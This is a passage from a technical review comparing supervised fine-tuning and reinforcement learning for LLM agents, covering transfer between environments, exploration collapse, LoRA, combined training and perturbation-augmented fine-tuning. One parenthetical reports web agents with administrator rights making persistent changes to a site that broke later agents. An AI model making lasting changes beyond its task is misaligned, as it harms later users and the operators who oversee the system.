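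An environment may also do less harm when the agent learns less from it. SciWorld ranked first but produced the smallest improvement in the training environment. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training for longer in Sokoban, until success there had risen by 68 points from either start. With the SFT start, this agent still succeeded in WebShop 36.9% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the agent trained in ALFWorld, but its score in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%. The amount learned does not explain all the differences between environments, but longer training did reduce Sokoban's advantage.

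### Adding irrelevant detail

State richness is easier to change than planning complexity, so Liu and colleagues tested it by adding irrelevant text to the training environments. In ALFWorld, they added sentences about objects such as a dusty jar or a greasy pan. In WebShop, they added advertisements and unsuitable products. In Sokoban, they described rubble and sealed doors in places the player could not reach. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. They gave each attempt a 50% chance of including the extra text, because too much of it made the tasks hard to learn.

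With this change, 11 of 15 held-out scores rose, three fell and one did not move. The average improvement was 2.8 points. The largest was in WebShop after training in Sokoban from the RL start, from 15.0% to 24.8%. Agents learned about as much in the training environment as before, with differences of at most four points. (Several percentage changes in the paper do not match its success rates, so these figures come from the success rates.)

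The intervention is better evidence than the ranking of four environments because it changes the text but not the task. It reduced the damage from RL, but only one of the 15 scores was above the starting model's. The amount of information may also not be the cause. The added sentences varied between attempts, so the agent saw longer and more varied states, and variety might help by itself. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would separate the two explanations.

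### Reasoning before acting

Liu and colleagues normally had the agent write out its reasoning before each action. When they removed this step from both training and testing, most held-out scores fell, some drastically. After training in ALFWorld, starting from the SFT model, the agent succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with written reasoning and 1.0% without it.

Reasoning often did not help in the training environment. From the RL start, success in ALFWorld rose by 47.2 points with reasoning and 51.2 without. From the SFT start, the improvement in Sokoban was 35.7 points with reasoning and 60.7 without. A developer who tested only in the training environment might reasonably remove the reasoning to save time and money, and would not notice the loss in other environments.

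Liu and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, an agent learns shortcuts that work only in the training environment. Held-out tests in Sokoban are a partial exception, because agents trained in WebShop or SciWorld did better there without reasoning. The comparison also lacks scores for the starting models without reasoning, so part of the performance gap may come from being unable to reason during the test rather than from what the agent learned in training. Written reasoning does not make an agent safer in every respect. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the model trained with it invented missing tools far more often.

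### What SFT before RL protects

The two starting models also show how earlier SFT affects later RL. The SFT data included WebShop and ALFWorld but not Sokoban.

| Held-out test | Further RL in | In the SFT data? | RL start: before → after | SFT start: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Sokoban | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 34.4% → 15.2% | 38.3% → 30.5% |
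| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

Later RL did much less damage in the environments that the SFT data covered. The recordings from WebShop and ALFWorld came from a model's own attempts, including the failed ones. Exposure to how an environment responds may therefore be enough to protect performance there, even when the recordings are not good examples to copy.

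In Sokoban, which the data did not cover, further training lowered scores by four or five points from the SFT start but raised them slightly from the RL start. Before that training, the SFT start was slightly better at Sokoban than the RL start, so SFT had not removed the ability, though it may have made it easier to lose. This is a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' warning that SFT can erase abilities it does not cover, and it rests on a single uncovered environment with low scores.

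### Why the two sets of results differ

Held-out scores rose on average for Xi and colleagues and fell for Liu and colleagues. The choice of environments cannot fully explain this difference, because both groups tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop and got different results there too.

| Model | ALFWorld training, WebShop test | WebShop training, ALFWorld test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
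| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, RL start | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, SFT start | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The starting models are probably part of the reason. The Qwen models had no earlier training in these environments, so RL in one could teach them basic habits that helped in another, such as writing a valid action or continuing after a poor result. The Llama models had already practised in WebShop, so they had less to gain from learning these habits and more existing skill to lose. Before that practice, the Llama model's success rate in WebShop was close to zero. Its score of 15% after training in ALFWorld is therefore far below its score at the start of RL, but still above the original model's.

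Earlier practice does not fully explain the difference, though. The RL start had no special training in ALFWorld, but its score there still fell by 15 points after RL in WebShop. In the sequential experiments by Xi and colleagues, agents that had trained thoroughly in WebShop lost at most 1.4 points there after RL in a second environment, while the RL start, with only 20 steps of practice, lost more than half of its WebShop success. A skill may survive later RL better once the agent has learned it well, but the two teams also used different models and settings.

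The two studies also set up and scored the tasks differently. Liu and colleagues listed the valid actions in all four environments, while Xi and colleagues did so only in BabyAI. An agent without the list has to learn more about writing valid commands, a skill it may be able to use elsewhere. In WebShop, Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes, while Xi and colleagues used a version that also gives partial credit for a product that meets only some of the requirements.

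Xi and colleagues used no SFT, and Liu and colleagues used it only to prepare a starting model, so neither study shows whether SFT alone would have done better or worse than RL in new environments. Comparisons of the two methods across different collections of tool calls address that question more directly, though these collections usually differ less from each other than a shop does from a puzzle.

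### Fewer different ways to succeed

An agent may also have to continue RL in the new environment. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with small models in Sokoban, Sudoku and the grid game FrozenLake. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@8 before and after RL with PPO. Pass@1 is the success rate with a single attempt, and Pass@8 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

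| Model | Sokoban, Pass@1 | Sokoban, Pass@8 | FrozenLake, Pass@1 | FrozenLake, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 5.5% → 16.9% | 25.8% → 35.9% | 8.1% → 22.8% | 32.8% → 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 16.3% → 25.6% | 47.3% → 34.0% | 17.2% → 22.1% | 49.2% → 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12.5% → 31.4% | 35.9% → 35.5% | 6.9% → 7.6% | 26.9% → 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.3% → 21.2% | 33.2% → 39.8% | 10.2% → 10.8% | 41.0% → 24.6% |

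The success rate for a single attempt rose in every case, but in FrozenLake the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts fell for all four models. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. It also occurred in Sokoban with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which succeeded on 25.6% of single attempts. If its attempts were independent and all puzzles equally hard, it would have solved about 91% of puzzles at least once in eight attempts. It solved 34.0%, so its attempts at a given puzzle mostly succeeded or failed together. Repeating a task then helps little, and RL has few successes to learn from on the puzzles the model cannot yet solve.

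The collapse did not occur in every case. In Sokoban, Pass@8 rose for the smallest Qwen model and for Llama, and hardly changed for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures improved with training. Most of the results come from single training runs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar each environment's text is to the model. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between as it predicts the text. Perplexity was 164 for Sokoban boards, although each square holds one of only seven symbols, and between 6 and 12 for the ordinary language of ALFWorld and WebShop.

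Giving the positions of the player, boxes and targets as coordinates lowered the perplexity of Sokoban to about 20. With this description, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a Pass@1 of 52.7% and a Pass@8 of 53.9% after RL. Training failed when the researchers kept the format but filled it with random positions, so the coordinates had to be accurate. A clearer description of the environment can therefore help as much as changing the training method, or more.

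The best results came from adding a round of SFT before RL. The model first played the game, describing the board and predicting how each move would change it. The researchers replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true boards, trained the model on these corrected records, and then applied RL. In Sokoban, Pass@1 rose to 59.8% and Pass@8 to 69.5%. When they left the model's own descriptions uncorrected, the figures were 39.2% and 44.2%. The method therefore requires access to the environment's true state, which many real services cannot supply.

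The skills the model learned this way were specific to the game. After training in Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake tasks with one attempt and 49.2% with eight, compared with 17.2% and 49.2% before training.

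## Comparisons with matched data, and training by both methods in turn

RL's lead over SFT may come partly from how researchers ran the two methods. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons don't separate the effects of optimisation, data quality and model capability. When researchers hold some of these factors fixed, RL's lead becomes smaller and less consistent.

### Six model sizes and three collections of tool calls

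Laskar and colleagues trained each of their six Qwen3 models in three ways: SFT alone, GRPO alone, and SFT on half of the examples followed by GRPO on the other half. They did this with each of the three collections of tool calls and with a mixture of up to 20,000 examples from each collection.

| | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 56,443 | 9,715 | 46,204 |
| Share with several turns of conversation | 0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |
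| Share that need several calls at once | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0% |
| Share that need no call | 0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |

Every model saw the same prompt format. The researchers removed near-duplicates, which eliminated more than half of Glaive, and then set aside 1,000 test examples from each collection. A test answer counted as correct only if it contained every expected call with the right arguments. The GRPO reward was more lenient and gave partial credit for the format, the tool names and the arguments. When an example needed no call, the reward was 1 if the model made none and 0 if it made any.

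The table gives accuracy averaged over the six sizes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0% | 30.5% | 27.0% | 27.8% |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1% | 46.7% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0% | 25.8% | 28.2% | 26.5% |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 42.9% |
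| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7% | 75.3% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1% | 43.8% | 44.3% | 43.9% |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7% | 64.8% | 76.5% | 65.1% |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0% | 23.2% | 28.0% | 24.4% |

When the training and test examples came from the same collection, SFT was the best method in 15 of 18 settings and always beat the untrained model. In the other 54 settings, GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. GRPO led SFT by less than one point on average across these 54, but 18 of them used the mixture for training, which includes examples from the test collection. In the 36 settings without training examples from the test collection, GRPO was best in 25 and led SFT by 1.4 points on average.

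### What the average hides

GRPO's small average lead combines two large differences that nearly cancel. On xLAM, GRPO was about 12 points ahead of SFT after training on Glaive and about 13 points behind after training on ToolACE. In the other four pairings of different collections, it led by an average of 2.4 points. The scores on xLAM for each size show where the large differences come from:

| Parameters | Untrained | SFT on Glaive | GRPO on Glaive | SFT on ToolACE | GRPO on ToolACE |
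|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.0% | 45.5% | 70.9% | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 68.1% | 43.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| 4 billion | 76.6% | 68.4% | 79.2% | 75.5% | 41.4% |
| 8 billion | 75.3% | 74.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.8% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| 32 billion | 78.3% | 80.5% | 79.3% | 81.5% | 57.0% |

SFT on Glaive badly damaged the two smallest models, did less harm to the middle sizes and slightly helped the largest. The damage from GRPO on ToolACE has no obvious relation to model size. It was severe for three models and absent for the others, which suggests that some training runs went wrong. Repeated runs would test this, but each setting has only one score.

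SFT on Glaive may have caused the damage by teaching the models to make only one call at a time. No Glaive example needs several calls at once, while 54.2% of xLAM examples do. A model that never made more than one call could therefore score at most about 46% on xLAM, and the two smallest models scored 45.5% and 43.5%. Laskar and colleagues also suspect that Glaive's largely single-call format is the cause, but they do not report how many calls the models made. GRPO on the same examples did not cause this damage, so the examples alone do not explain it.

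The large share of ToolACE examples that need no call might explain the GRPO result, since a model that learned to withhold calls too often would do badly on xLAM, where every example needs one. But Glaive has an even larger share of such examples, and GRPO on Glaive raised xLAM scores at every size. The published shares are also hard to reconcile with the scores. If the test sets resemble the training sets and a correct decision not to call counts as a success, a model that never called a tool would score about 56% on ToolACE and 73% on Glaive, yet no trained model scored above 33.1% on ToolACE or 48.3% on Glaive. Neither explanation has been tested.

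Training on the mixture removed most of the difference between the methods. SFT averaged 82.5% on xLAM and GRPO 81.6%, and no model of any size fell below 77%. This supports the data view, but doesn't show how the models would handle a kind of tool call absent from all three collections.

With 1,000 test examples, a score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.6 points, so many of the individual wins are small enough that they could be due to chance. All the models belong to one family. GRPO used much more computation per example, and the researchers did not equalise it. The test never runs the tool calls, so it cannot measure recovery from errors.

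RL's lead was clearer on longer tasks in *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a model for business software. SFT and RL started from the same model, which already had some RL training. On multi-turn tool calls, SFT lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%, while RL raised it to 59.5%. On a mostly single-turn test of customer-management tasks, the starting model scored 0.84, RL 0.86 and SFT 0.88. The developers chose RL because their customers' tasks take several turns, but they caution that the result might differ for a model without earlier RL.

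### How low-rank adaptation changes the comparison

SFT's strong results in the Qwen3 comparison depend on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As *TUDUM* (2026), a report on a Turkish reasoning model, explains, LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product supplies the update. In the usual form, the model then uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

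The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. With $r$ = 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead, or 1.6% as many. The update can change the matrix in at most 32 independent directions, which may limit how much of the model's earlier ability SFT can overwrite.

Laskar and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at 4 billion parameters, testing each model on the collection it had trained on:

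| Collection | Untrained | SFT with LoRA | Full SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6% | 88.0% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| ToolACE | 28.1% | 30.4% | 22.8% | 25.5% |
| Glaive | 45.3% | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.1% |

The ranking of SFT and RL depended on the form of SFT. SFT with LoRA beat GRPO on all three collections, but SFT with full fine-tuning would have lost to GRPO on all three, and on two it did worse than no training.

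The Beijing directory experiment in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* and the card game experiment of Chu and colleagues both used full SFT, so some of RL's lead in them may be specific to the comparison with full fine-tuning. But the comparison at 4 billion parameters covers only familiar collections, so it is not direct evidence that LoRA would have helped the Beijing agent when its tools changed.

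The full fine-tuning may also have been unusually weak. It used a single learning rate, a tenth of the rate for LoRA, and software in which other researchers have found faults. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced one fault to DeepSpeed, a library for training on several processors. When DeepSpeed split a batch into pieces and kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory, only the first piece affected the weights. A smaller fault, in how the software averaged the loss, also affected LLaMA-Factory, which Laskar and colleagues used for SFT. They ran the full fine-tuning through DeepSpeed with each batch split into four pieces, but they do not say where they kept the optimiser's data, so it is unclear whether the larger fault affected their training.

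LoRA is not always better than full training. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their attempts, LoRA reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on competition mathematics. The same paper cites earlier work in which LoRA fell 13% behind in large-scale SFT. LoRA may learn less from a large set of examples but preserve more of the original model, which would suit a developer who expects the tools to change.

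### Does RL generalise better because of the examples it learns from?

In effect, GRPO learns only from tasks that the model solves in some attempts but not in all. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this selection explains RL's advantage. If they are right, SFT on suitably chosen examples should generalise as well as RL.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which accept images and text. The tasks were to name the object in a photograph and to locate an object from a description. Each model made eight attempts at every training example. The researchers called an example easy if all eight were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise.

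SFT on hard examples alone raised the larger model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but cut its accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other artistic images of the same objects by 14.1. SFT on medium examples raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points. The researchers then compared SFT on all the examples with GRPO and with SFT on filtered examples. The table averages accuracy over four tests that differ from the training data:

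| Parameters | SFT, all examples | GRPO | SFT, medium only | SFT, easy and medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 57.6% | 59.5% | 60.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores average 61.1%.)

SFT did better than GRPO once it skipped the hard examples, which were only 13.5% of the larger model's image-classification data. Keeping the easy examples helped further, although GRPO learns nothing from them. The benefit therefore comes mainly from leaving out examples that the model cannot yet solve. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that SFT does less damage when its examples are close to what the base model would write. This result is compatible with their argument, because the model did not produce the answer to a hard example in any of eight attempts.

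These experiments used LoRA. With full fine-tuning, SFT on all the examples did much worse on artistic images, and GRPO's lead there grew from 3.4 to 15.6 points in the smaller model and from 1.8 to 18.3 in the larger one. Filtering the SFT examples by difficulty closed the gap in the larger model, but in the smaller one SFT remained 5.6 points behind GRPO. This is the most direct evidence that full fine-tuning can exaggerate RL's advantage on unfamiliar inputs, although the models classified images and used no tools.

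Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested the selection explanation on a counting task and got the opposite result. He wrote down his predictions before training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For the supervised version he used rejection sampling, in which he sampled 192 answers to each problem from the base model and trained on the correct ones, rather than on answers from an outside source. He tried nine settings of this method for each set of problems and chose the best, but used a single, untuned recipe for GRPO.

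Chaudhry then restricted both methods to the 73 problems out of 100 that the model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. GRPO reached 77.8%, while rejection sampling reached 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3%. Restricting the problems did not help rejection sampling, which had scored 69.6% with all 100. Sampling fresh answers from the updated model in three rounds raised rejection sampling's score to 70.1%, closing about 30% of its gap with GRPO.

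The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rejection sampling trains only on correct answers that the model itself wrote, so it already excludes the hard examples that hurt performance in the image tasks, leaving little for further filtering to remove. The experiments also measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured performance on unfamiliar inputs, while Chaudhry's clearest results are for new problems of the kind used in training. On his harder test, GRPO models hit the length limit in 20 to 55% of their answers, so he draws no conclusion from it.

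Filtering may therefore explain why SFT does harm, but not everything that RL adds. GRPO also learns from failed attempts and samples from the current model at every step. Chen and colleagues compared forgetting in Llama and Qwen models and found that fresh examples removed most of SFT's disadvantage. In the counting task, where SFT's disadvantage was in learning the new task, fresh examples removed less than a third of it.

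### More attempts and more searches

An agent can improve by solving familiar problems more reliably or by solving some that were previously out of reach. A single accuracy figure mixes the two. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, separated them by varying the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of searches allowed in each attempt, $T$. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a question with the same limit on searches, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

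$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

An agent that succeeds in 8 of 64 attempts, for instance, has a 12.5% chance with one attempt and a 42% chance with four.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions by SFT and by GRPO, using LoRA for both. Half of the questions needed two independent searches, as when comparing two people's ages. The other half needed two chained searches, as when finding the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

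| Kind of question | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without a tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

RL solved nine chained questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that RL did not. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence that RL went beyond the base model is much weaker. RL solved five questions that the base model did not, and the base model solved one that RL did not, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

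With only one attempt, the base model answered 36.3% of the chained questions correctly and the RL model 33.5%, so RL would not have helped a user who runs the agent once. More searches did not give the RL model an advantage either, since both models' scores levelled off at two. RL seems to have made the model better at using its search results without teaching it to search for longer.

SFT made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a chained question, the base model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of searches, the RL model 45.5 and the SFT model 14.7. An agent with few alternatives may struggle when its usual search fails, although nobody tested this by changing or disabling the search tool.

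Zhai and colleagues conclude that the learning signal causes the difference, because both methods used the same 200 questions. But the training trajectories differed. SFT used one recorded trajectory per question, which the researchers built from notes on where the answers were. Under GRPO, the model made eight attempts at each question in each of ten passes, or 16,000 in all. A fairer test would give SFT many varied recordings of successful searches.

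Chaudhry found the reverse pattern in the counting task. GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, but with 64 attempts the base model solved 98.0% of the problems and the GRPO models about 96%. The base model's score with 64 attempts left almost no room for improvement, so this result cannot rule out gains on harder tasks. Researchers have not settled whether RL gives agents new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

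### SFT followed by RL

Many developers use SFT first so that RL starts with some successful attempts. This rarely helped in the Qwen3 comparison, where the combination was best in only 1 of 18 settings even with matching collections of examples. Splitting the examples between the stages keeps the total equal but may leave too few for each stage.

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, found a clear benefit from using both methods in turn to train agents that operate live websites. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on successful trajectories from a 70-billion-parameter one, then trained it with GRPO. They tried 1,370 configurations on two sets of tasks, MiniWoB++ and the harder WorkArena, and tested on both new goals for familiar tasks and entirely new tasks.

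| Training | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| RL | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |

On MiniWoB++, SFT followed by RL matched the best result from SFT alone with about 55% of the computation, including the computation used to produce the recordings. It worked best when RL began early, though not immediately. On new WorkArena tasks, it scored only 2.4 points higher than SFT alone, and each score had a standard error of 2 points.

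Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the conflict with the Qwen3 comparison. The untrained Llama model completed fewer than one in ten WorkArena tasks, so RL alone had few successes to reinforce. The untrained Qwen3 models already solved 66 to 78% of xLAM examples, and partial credit gave RL a signal even when they failed. When RL already has this much signal, SFT beforehand is less necessary and can do harm if it narrows what the model tries.

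(The web agents also changed their own environment. With administrator rights on WorkArena, one added a link to its homepage to save steps when ordering hardware. The change remained after the task, and later agents that encountered such altered pages failed.)

How long SFT runs can matter as much as whether RL follows it. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reused the card game of Chu and colleagues and tested the model throughout SFT. Accuracy with the new card values peaked early, at about checkpoint 140, then fell while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Subsequent RL recovered some of the loss but rarely exceeded the early peak. RL worked only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of the training tasks and so gave RL a useful mix of successes and failures.

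The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics. Its average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 51.1% during SFT, and RL brought it back to 54.6%. By this account, RL repaired damage from excessive SFT more than it taught a general skill. However, the researchers found the early peak from results on the changed tests. A developer who doesn't know what will change can't use such tests to decide when to stop SFT.

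Agents with similar final accuracy can also differ in what they have learned about their tools. *PRIOR* (2026) compared models trained by SFT on recordings with low, medium or high levels of tool use, then by identical RL. They reached similar accuracy, but the models from the medium and high groups did worse with their tools than without them, while the model from the low group did about equally well either way. An agent that can answer without its tools might appear robust when they break only because it did not need them.

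Running SFT after RL is riskier than the reverse. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that this order substantially degrades the model. A possible reason is that SFT changes the weights much more than RL does and so overwrites what the model learned from RL.

### Alternating or blending the two methods

Some researchers alternate SFT and RL or combine them in the same update. In mathematics, the advantage of these mixed methods largely disappeared when Limozin and colleagues corrected the software faults. The corrections raised the average score of SFT alone on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%. On six mathematics tests, corrected SFT followed by RL reached 57.0%, ahead of the best published mixed method at 53.2%. On three tests outside mathematics, that mixed method scored higher, at 62.5% against 59.9%.

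Alternation did better in a tool-use experiment with very small models. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 300 multi-turn tasks. With RL alone, the model increasingly misused the special markers that open and close a tool call, until its replies contained almost nothing else. Alternating RL with SFT on the correct solutions to failed tasks prevented this. The best version also trained the model on written reflections about its attempts.

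The researchers then tested the models on a separate benchmark with unfamiliar tools, using either the call format from training or a new one.

| Training | Original benchmark | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| RL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| SFT, then RL | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| RL alternating with SFT on failures | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
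| The same, with reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

After SFT, the model kept using the call format it had learned, even when the prompt specified another. RL ruined the model's performance in the familiar format but left its ability to use tools nearly intact, as testing in a new format showed. A developer who tested only one format would have concluded that training had destroyed this ability, blaming RL if the format was familiar and SFT if it was new. Alternating the two methods avoided both extremes, but in either format the untrained model used the new tools better than any trained model.

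## Training on deliberately disturbed examples

Most of the SFT agents described so far were trained on recordings in which the tools always worked and kept the same names. Their failures could therefore come from SFT itself or from these clean, narrow recordings. One way to tell is to run SFT on deliberately disturbed recordings.

Lv and colleagues did this in the Beijing directory and call the approach Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). The model, loss and training settings match their earlier SFT experiment, and only the dataset differs:

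$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \cup \alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ alters recordings, and $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that are altered, normally 0.3. Altered recordings replace clean ones, so the agent doesn't get more data.

### Three ways to alter a recording

To discourage an agent from carrying on as though every call had worked, the researchers insert an unexpected result and a call that deals with it. If $a_i$ is the original call and $o_i$ its result, the recording changes as follows:

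$$\{a_i, o_i\} \rightarrow \{a_i, o_{\text{change}}, a_i', o_i\}.$$

To teach refusal, they replace the result with a fatal error and end the recording with a refusal:

$$\{a_i, o_i, a_{i+1}\} \rightarrow \{a_i, o_{\text{fatal}}, a_{\text{end}}\}.$$

To reduce reliance on names, they have a language model rewrite tool names and documentation, using synonyms and small insertions. Applied to the phone-number task, the alterations might look like this (`find_place_position` is an invented name):

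| Recording | Contents |
|---|---|
| Clean | `caller_id_lookup` returns the place's name. `search_map_coordinates` returns its coordinates, and the agent reports them. |
| Unexpected result | The first lookup works. `search_map_coordinates` returns an error that recommends `find_place_position`. The agent calls that tool, gets the coordinates and reports them. |
| Fatal error | The first lookup works. `search_map_coordinates` returns an error, and no other tool can find coordinates. The agent answers that it cannot find the location with the available tools. |
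| Reworded tool | The tool list contains `find_place_position`, with a new description, instead of `search_map_coordinates`. The agent calls it by its new name and reports the coordinates. |

The agent's first call to a broken tool is reasonable because nothing in the history shows that the call will fail, so training on it does no harm.

### Results in the Beijing directory

Lv and colleagues tested PAFT on one difficult change from each of their four groups of tests. For the first three, the table gives retention minus 100%, so a loss of accuracy appears as a negative number.

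| Agent | Familiar name, old use forbidden | Error naming a spare tool | Reversed order (as labelled) | Refusal after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −29.8% | −8.5% | −8.5% | 12.2% |
| SFT, step 200 | −67.7% | −48.2% | −39.9% | 0.3% |
| PAFT, step 200 | +28.6% | +26.5% | +22.7% | 99.3% |
| SFT, step 400 | −53.9% | −45.4% | −32.5% | 0.0% |
| PAFT, step 400 | +5.6% | +4.9% | −2.8% | 97.8% |
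| SFT, step 800 | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| PAFT, step 800 | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

Training on the altered recordings almost eliminated the performance loss from misleading descriptions, and the refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The plain SFT agent had failed to refuse because its training recordings contained no refusals, not because of the loss function, which was the same for both agents.

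Training with one kind of alteration at a time supports the same explanation:

| Altered recordings (step 800) | Familiar name, old use forbidden | Error naming a spare tool | Reversed order (as labelled) | Refusal after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected results only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

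Each kind of disturbed example mainly fixed the failure it was designed for. An agent that had learned to recover from errors still almost never refused, so recovering and knowing when to stop seem to be separate skills. However, practice with unexpected results also reduced the loss from misleading descriptions by 20 percentage points.

The agent did worse on all four tests when 20% of recordings were altered instead of 30%, and refusal fell to 90.4%. It also did slightly worse with 40% than with 30%. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many altered recordings dilute the clean ones, but most of these differences are small and each setting had only one reported run.

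### Problems with the comparison

The column for reversed order probably reports results from a different test. In the detailed results, the plain SFT agent lost 52% of its accuracy when the lookups ran backwards, not the 28% in this column. The column's figures for the base model and for plain SFT at every step exactly match the results for the medical directory. If the PAFT figures also come from that test, nobody has shown that altered recordings help with a reversed order. That would also explain why rewording tools was so effective in this column, because the medical directory is largely the old one with twelve new tool names.

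The redirection figures for plain SFT don't match either. In the detailed results, the agent lost 21 to 41% of its accuracy, depending on the tool, while the summary gives 45.3%. PAFT's loss of 5.3% is smaller than any of these.

PAFT's gains at step 200 look odd because they suggest the agent did better after the tools changed. Lv and colleagues probably measured PAFT against the plain agent's original accuracy at the same step, which was only 65.6% at step 200. If so, PAFT solved about 84% of tasks with the misleading description at step 200 and 79% at step 800. The paper does not give PAFT's own accuracy in the original setting, so readers cannot check this.

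It also doesn't report how often the agent wrongly refuses solvable tasks. The agent evidently does not refuse after every error, because it did well when an error named a spare tool. It is harder when the agent has to find the spare tool itself. In the earlier tests, the error in that case read "This tool is unavailable now", while the fatal error read "The tool is not available." The agent can tell whether to continue only from the list of tools, and PAFT has no reported result on the solvable version.

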